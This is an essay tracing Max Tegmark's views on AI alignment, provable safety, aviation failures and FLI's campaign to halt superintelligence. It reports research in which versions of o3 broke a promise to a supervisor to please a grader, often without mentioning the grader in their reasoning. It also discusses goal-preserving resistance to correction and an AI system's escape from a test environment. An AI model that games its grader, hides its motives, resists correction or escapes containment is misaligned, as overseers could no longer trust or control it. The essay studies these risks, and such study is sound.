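Tegmark says value alignment requires a machine to understand human goals, adopt them and retain them. Understanding is difficult because people leave so much unsaid. In *Friendly AI*, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Machines could instead infer goals from what people do, but a single action has many possible explanations. A machine that sees a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby might conclude that the firefighter went in because she was cold. It would have to watch many people in many situations to rule that out.

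This part has turned out easier than it looked in 2018, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer about what people want without acting on it.

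A machine may understand human goals without adopting them. Tegmark compared this to politics, where voters can know exactly what a politician wants and still not want it themselves. He also saw a problem of timing, because a machine may be too limited to understand human goals while it is still easy to correct, and powerful enough to resist correction by the time it understands them. If it improves very quickly, the period when it understands them and can still be corrected could last only days or hours. Some researchers therefore hope to build machines that let people switch them off and change their goals, a property called corrigibility.

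In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training instead of putting this information in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved a prompt or realised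 that it was taking a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would break the promise more often in the second copy, where the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers found the reverse in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at two points in its training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
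|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the striking change is how honest it became once it believed that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, so it was not just becoming more responsive to documents of any kind.

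These versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the result does not show that the models people use behave this way. The trend also varied between tasks. But the result is good evidence that Tegmark was right to separate understanding goals from adopting them. The later model could tell what the leaders wanted and what the grader would reward, and training had made it act on what the grader would reward. More training of the same kind may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks.

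Omohundro and Bostrom's argument suggests that the remaining part, retention, should happen by default. A machine is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal tomorrow, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. Similarly, few people would accept a brain implant that raised their intelligence but made them want to kill their families. This tendency would help if the machine had adopted the right goals, but it would be terrible if the machine had adopted the wrong ones, because it would protect them just as firmly.

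Tegmark doubted that goals are so stable. Adults no longer want to watch *Teletubbies*, and people use birth control even though evolution gave them sexual desire so that they would reproduce. A machine might also discover that its goal makes no sense. If it were trying to get as many souls as possible into heaven and found out that souls do not exist, it could keep the goal and still not know what to do next. Bostrom also listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust its promises. The argument for stable goals therefore describes a tendency and does not guarantee that a machine will keep its goals.

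### Whose values?

Even a complete technical solution would not settle whose values the machine should have. Tegmark pointed out that people have no great consensus on values. If they refuse to discuss the matter and someone builds AGI anyway, he said, the choice will fall to "a bunch of dudes in some tech company". He saw no reason to think their skill at programming AI qualifies them to speak for humanity's future happiness. He wanted as many people as possible to join the discussion.

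The promise experiment shows why this worry is separate from the technical one. The model could either please the grader or do what OpenAI's leaders preferred. A model that always did what the leaders preferred would be a technical success, but it would also put them in the position Tegmark warned about. It would resemble the enslaved god of *Life 3.0*, whose effects depend on the people who control it.

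Broad participation would not by itself settle whose values a machine should have. Suppose one third of people rank privacy first, safety second and free speech third. Another third rank safety first, free speech second and privacy third, and the rest rank free speech first, privacy second and safety third. Two thirds of people then prefer privacy to safety, a different two thirds prefer safety to free speech, and another two thirds prefer free speech to privacy. Whichever value the machine puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. Someone has to choose the procedure that settles such cases, and that choice gives some people more influence than others.

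Fridman offered the United States Constitution as a precedent. A small group of white men wrote down goals for a country, and the result held up well in some ways and failed miserably in others. But people could amend it later, which might not be possible with a superintelligence's goals.

### Kindergarten ethics in the cockpit

Tegmark proposed to start by building "kindergarten ethics", rules that almost everyone accepts, into today's machines without waiting for agreement on everything else. For example, a passenger aircraft should never fly into a building or a mountain, and a car should not let anyone drive it into a crowd. A determined expert might get around such a rule, but most people who want to hurt others lack the skill. Tegmark thought machines did not already have these rules because people had been too lazy to add them.

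His main example was Germanwings Flight 9525. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The plane descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that an automatic alarm to pull up had sounded in the last half-minute. The plane's equipment could detect the mountain but could only sound a warning.

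A simple rule would have blocked Lubitz's command by making the autopilot refuse any target altitude lower than the ground ahead, except on approach to an airport. But he could still have switched the autopilot off and flown into the mountain by hand, so a rule that reliably stopped him would also have to overrule the manual controls. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used a system on its F-16 fighters that takes over to avoid hitting the ground, and it has saved more than ten pilots. But those pilots wanted to live, and the system lets them override it, which a system meant to stop a murderous pilot could not do.

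The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when software works against the pilots. A system called MCAS pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be pointing up so steeply that its wings might lose lift. Preventing that is the kind of uncontroversial rule Tegmark asks for. But MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 wrongly showed the nose far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, the pilots could not keep pulling it back up, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also crashed after a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push its nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

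The Lion Air plane had shown the same fault the evening before, but that crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, but they could not move the controls by hand at such high speed. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The 737 MAX passengers needed pilots who could overrule the machine, but always giving humans the final say would have failed the Germanwings passengers, who needed a machine that could overrule a human.

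Airlines made nearly 40 million flights a year around the time of these crashes. If a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner about twice a decade, that is roughly one flight in 190 million. An aircraft guardian that stopped every such crash would still do more harm than good if its own errors brought down more than one flight in 190 million.

Kindergarten ethics is still useful after this test, but laziness is only part of the problem. Everyone can agree that a plane should not hit a mountain, but the machine still has to detect where the mountain is. Kindergarten ethics works best when a machine can safely refuse a command. A car that wrongly detects a crowd can stop and wait, which would be annoying but rarely fatal. A plane has to keep flying, so its software needs several independent sources of information and a safe response when they conflict. Boeing moved in this direction when it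 changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if their readings were very different.

### Proof instead of a good record

Tegmark wanted people's trust in machines to be based on understanding how they work. He complained that a computer might recommend surgery with no explanation except that it had been trained on five terabytes of data. Even the people who built AlphaZero could explain a brilliant chess move only by pointing to huge tables of numbers. A proof that a self-driving car would never swerve into oncoming traffic would reassure him more than hearing that it had never crashed.

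A good record proves less than it seems to. If a car's true crash rate were three per million trips, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing a million trips without a crash. The record also gives little evidence of how the car would handle situations it has not met. Højmark and colleagues' work reveals a deeper problem, which is that a model whose only goal is to please its grader can have a perfect record for as long as someone is grading it.

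Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) later turned the idea into a detailed proposal in *Provably safe systems*. Humans would write down what a system must never do. An AI would then write the program together with a mathematical proof that it obeys, and secure hardware would refuse to run any program whose proof does not check out. People would not have to understand the program or trust the AI that wrote it, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A complete proof checker can be about 300 lines long, short enough for a person to read.

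They expected the finished programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to prove much about. A network would learn the skill, and other tools would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with his colleague Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted it into a short Python program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the network's training data. Addition follows a simple rule, though, and nobody knows whether most of what a large language model does can be reduced to rules in this way.

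Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander was free of certain internal faults, but not that the craft would land safely on Mars. Software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on such missions. A proof that a machine can never make harmful DNA would need a model of what DNA does in the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need accurate initial measurements, and a buyer would still have to check that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

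The 737 MAX crashes support Dickson's argument. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code matched its specification would not have prevented them. Tegmark and Omohundro give "a plane refusing to fly into buildings" as an example of what they want, but they also list sensors whose readings are provably true among the problems still to solve. Without such sensors, engineers can prove only that the plane will not fly into a building that its instruments detect.

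A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked the most ambitious version of the idea. Engineers could instead prove that a DNA machine will not make any pathogen on a list, or that a computer will not let anyone in without the right password. These are much better targets because they mostly concern symbols, but they are less ambitious than the guaranteed control of AGI that Tegmark and Omohundro promised.

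Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon become very good at finding proofs, and its mathematical results in 2026 have shown they were right. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs. His main objections concern the earlier steps of describing the world accurately and stating what counts as harm, which remain difficult even when AI finds proofs faster.

Looking inside neural networks can help even where a proof is out of reach. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted tools that would diagnose whether a system is trustworthy, make it more so and eventually guarantee that it is. Unlike a guarantee, a diagnosis is useful even if it misses some cases. In tests designed to provoke grader-pleasing, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 mentioned the grader in its written reasoning in 30–32% of cases but acted to please it in 39–42%. Tools that examine the neurons directly might catch some of the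 cases that someone reading only the reasoning would miss.

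## From beneficial AI to a call to halt superintelligence, 2015 to 2026

When Tegmark and Fridman talked in 2018, FLI was funding research to make AI safe and was not asking anyone to stop building it. In January 2015 it had invited AI researchers, including some from companies that hoped to build AGI, to a meeting in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people then signed an open letter that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for this work, and by July it had picked 37 projects from nearly 300 applications.

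FLI held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. Participants voted on draft principles, and FLI kept the 23 with at least 90% support. Under one, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. Under another, AI that improves or copies itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures." Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed the principles. Companies could easily agree to them because they set no limits and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

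### Choosing a destination

On his podcast, Lex Fridman said he didn't like people to be terrified and asked how they could think about AI usefully. Tegmark replied that neither panicking nor dismissing the risk would help, even if the threat was real. He said people should instead find goals they share and then plan around the obstacles, like a student who decides what career she wants before worrying about getting cancer or being hit by a truck. He believed everyone could already agree to aim for AGI that "doesn't overpower us, but that empowers us".

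The comparison leaves out competition, which later became central to Tegmark's thinking. Unlike a student who stops to look for trucks, an AI company that stops may lose its lead to a competitor.

Tegmark also wanted people to think about what gives life meaning. If governments were willing to pay people a basic income for doing nothing, he said, they should also consider hiring many more teachers and nurses, because jobs give people much more than income. He thought people could keep doing things that machines do better, just as he would keep playing tennis even after a robot could beat him. He felt honoured to sit among Nobel laureates at faculty meetings, and saw no reason why people couldn't feel the same way about machines smarter than them.

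Even so, he already opposed a rush to build machines that do everything "better and cheaper" than people, which he described as making ourselves obsolete as fast as possible. He also opposed giving up technology, because that would leave humanity waiting for the next big asteroid or supervolcano. He still holds both views, but he is now less confident that safety research will be ready in time.

### From a pause to tool AI

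On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading lab paused.

Tegmark returned to Fridman's podcast in April. He said he had hoped that people's wisdom in managing AI would grow faster than its power, but powerful AI had proved easier to build than expected and safety work had gone more slowly. He listed things that companies had already done with powerful AI, though safety researchers once thought nobody should, such as teaching it to write code, connecting it to the internet, teaching it to manipulate people and letting other programs use it. Companies did these things partly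 out of recklessness and partly because the precautions would have ruled out most of what customers pay for. Later that month, Tegmark (2023) argued in an essay that efforts to control superintelligence were inadequate and that a race between nations to build AGI would be a "suicide race".

He developed that idea in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Tegmark replied that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose a suicide race if either finishes. He thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

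Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose two countries each score 0 if neither builds AGI. A country that builds it and keeps control scores 100, and its rival scores −100. If the AI escapes control, both score −1,000. Suppose also that the chance of keeping control is 50%, and that each country is equally likely to win if both race. One country's average score is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
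|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −550 |
| Country races | −450 | −500 |

A country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it does slightly better by racing too, so mutual fear can produce a race that neither side wants. Tegmark adds that countries in a race cut corners. If the chance of keeping control drops to 40% when both race, each scores −600, and holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. But a government that is 95% sure of keeping control would average +45 if it alone raced. Amodei and Tegmark both think loss of control is possible, but their disagreement about how likely it is matters more than the logic of races.

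Tegmark's alternative was to develop tool AI at full speed. He defined it as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Under his proposal, companies could not release AGI until they had shown they could control it, just as they cannot sell a drug before the US Food and Drug Administration approves it. The rules would also cover the development of AGI that might escape control. He thought each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and that the United States and China would then press the rest of the world to follow.

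This position differs greatly from the shared goal of 2018. Tegmark now argued that AGI would, for the time being, add little to what tool AI could provide, and that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. His argument about supervolcanoes is a weak objection to such a short wait, because geologists have estimated that the largest eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, which makes the chance of one in any 20 years about 0.1%. Disease is a more serious objection, because it kills tens of millions of people a year and AGI might cure some illnesses that tool AI could not. The definition of tool AI is also hard to apply. General-purpose models produced some of 2026's mathematical breakthroughs, and whether they count as tools depends on how well people can control them.

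Tegmark wanted companies to prove safety with numbers, citing jet engines and nuclear reactors as examples. He put the permitted risk of engine failure below 0.0001% per hour. To show that with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers need about three million hours without a failure, which is feasible for a large fleet. For reactors he gave the same percentage per year. The world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 years in total, so engineers have to calculate the risk from the ways in which parts can fail. Five of those reactors, all older designs, have had major meltdowns, roughly one for every 4,000 years of operation. AGI is more like a reactor than a jet engine because repeated disasters would be an unacceptable way to learn its failure rate, and engineers know far less about how it might fail.

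### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety, which organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

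In FLI's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposed prohibition is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right about the aim, but a requirement that nobody can yet meet has the same effect as a ban. The ban's exact scope is also unclear. The statement's introduction defines superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the announcement requires it to outperform them only on "most" tasks, which a machine could do much sooner.

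Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated the ban with Tegmark on a show hosted by Liron Shapira. Another podcast host, who sympathises with Tegmark, conceded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that Ball had a point about how hard it would be to turn the statement into effective policy. He disliked the idea of an FDA for AI, partly because he thinks patients should be free to try potentially life-saving medicines. A law would also have to specify how many scientists make up a consensus, who chooses them and how to measure public support.

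The Future of Life Institute had measured some of that support in its survey of 2,000 American adults. A clear majority, about 64%, thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Tegmark said in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people with no firm view, so the 64% figure is a better measure of support for a ban.

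In March 2026, FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats both conditions and adds more than 30 principles on topics such as off-switches, child safety and companies' legal liability. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. Tegmark, who helped coordinate the declaration, said companies were in a "race to replace" people, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The tech institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, supported the spirit of the principles and added that work is essential to human dignity, much as Tegmark had argued in 2018.

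The signatories also oppose legal personhood for AI and want companies to avoid designing systems that would deserve it. Avoiding such systems fits Tegmark's earlier warning against assuming that machines feel nothing, because it would prevent the moral problem. It would also rule out the conscious successors he had hoped for if humans died out.

FLI's allies had changed along with its demands. In 2017 it needed the agreement of the people building AI, but by 2026 it was appealing to voters and politicians instead. The signatories now included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. There were exceptions to this shift, such as Mustafa Suleyman, who had announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft four months before the declaration. In September, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone,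 2026) reported that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington, after a Senate briefing attended by both parties. Tegmark again called for an "FDA for AI".

By October, Tegmark had become much more pessimistic about living alongside superior minds. He told the physicist Brian Keating that superintelligence would be a new species that could build factories and copy itself, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. People keep horses because they are useful or pleasant, he said, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, they might treat residents who defended their homes as an obstacle. He asked why people should ever agree to give up control. He said the Nobel laureates at his faculty meetings were no threat because they had no power over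 him and broadly shared his goals. He no longer expected either to be true of superintelligence.

### "Nothing to worry about"

On the 2018 podcast, Tegmark said he found it funny that people from companies always said on discussion panels that there was "nothing to worry about", while only academics sometimes expressed concern. He cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to believe something when his income depends on not believing it. He said many people in companies were privately as worried as anyone else, but no chief executive wanted to be quoted beside a picture of the Terminator.

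"Always" was an exaggeration even then. In 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that enough safeguards are in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would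 check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a geometric mean probability of 1/4 and a perplexity of 4. A lower score is better. Labs' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and counted words in the same way. Perplexity is also of little use for comparing models with people, which the limits depend on. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, years before models could do most jobs. And a lab can make a model much better at acting on its own without improving its predictions.

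Sinclair's remark therefore explains less than it seemed to in 2018. If income made company leaders deny the risks, they should still be denying them, since far more money is now at stake. Financial interest could also explain their warnings, which might make their products sound powerful or encourage rules that hold back rivals, but then it doesn't predict whether leaders will stay silent or raise the alarm. Companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' statements, and Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which OpenAI said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

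Tegmark's more recent explanation is that the leaders are trapped. L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026), which introduces his interview with Corriere della Sera, reports that he described Musk and Altman this way and called on the world to intervene. His explanation fits the table above, where a country that would prefer nobody to race still races if it expects its rival to. It also fits Altman and Brockman's argument that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. They and Tegmark now agree that developers should have to show their systems are safe, but OpenAI's plan lets labs keep working towards superintelligence, while FLI would stop them before they reached it.

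### The case against a halt

Many of Tegmark's critics reject the premise that superintelligence is likely to escape control. In June 2023 he and Bengio argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate in Toronto. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it, and The Hub interviewed all four beforehand. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion at the start, and 61% agreed in the closing vote. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* explains that the voting system failed and the organisers collected the closing votes by email. Nobody knows how many people replied, so the small shift is weak evidence of who argued better.

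LeCun argued that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that engineers would build safe goals into machines as they developed them. He compared worrying about superintelligence to asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe before anyone had built one. This is a good argument against writing detailed safety rules for machines nobody has designed, but a weaker one against requiring approval. Jet engines are safe partly because manufacturers must demonstrate their safety before selling them. Engineers also learned from engines that failed, and after each failure people could still fix the next one.

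Mitchell thought the talk of extinction was speculative and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, such as spreading misinformation. She had also argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would hardly lack the common sense to understand what people wanted. Evidence from language models has since supported her point about understanding. But in the experiments on OpenAI's o3, the model could tell what the company's leaders wanted and still did what its grader rewarded, so understanding people's wishes does not ensure that a model will act on them.

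Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, has doubted such warnings for at least a decade. In 2016 he asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 92.5% of the 80 who replied said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, described a debate with Tegmark about whether rogue AI or human error explained an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need. Outside regulation and limited access make sense under either explanation. The disagreement matters more for a ban, because human error calls for better security, while a system that gets around good security is a reason not to build a stronger one.

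### Does a ban lead to "1984"?

In the "1984" scenario of *Life 3.0*, humans use a surveillance state to enforce a lasting ban on certain AI research. FLI's ban would end once both scientists and the public were convinced, so in principle it would only delay the choice among the book's twelve futures. In practice, it could last forever if either group remained unconvinced.

The longer a ban lasted, the more surveillance it would need. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres and specialised chips, so inspectors could enforce a short ban by monitoring a few companies and chip factories, without watching ordinary people. But better methods keep reducing the computing power required. Researchers, including some at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000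 chips today would take about 550 in five years and three in ten. Governments would then have to control machines that fit in an office, and eventually in a home. A ban might slow this trend, but Tegmark wants tool AI to advance at full speed, and many of the methods that reduce the computing power needed to train tools would do the same for superintelligence.

Tegmark argues that racing is more likely to lead to tyranny than a ban is. Amodei had hoped that democracies with powerful AI could bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of their triumph at the end of the Cold War. Tegmark instead expected an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. A commenter on the essay suggested that the real dispute is whether to worry more about losing control to machines or about permanent rule by other people. A ban reduces the first danger but increases the second the longer it lasts. Tegmark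 was willing to wait two decades, which is long enough for that to matter. A ban would therefore work best if governments used its early years, when enforcement is easiest, to pay for the research on control that FLI began funding in 2015.
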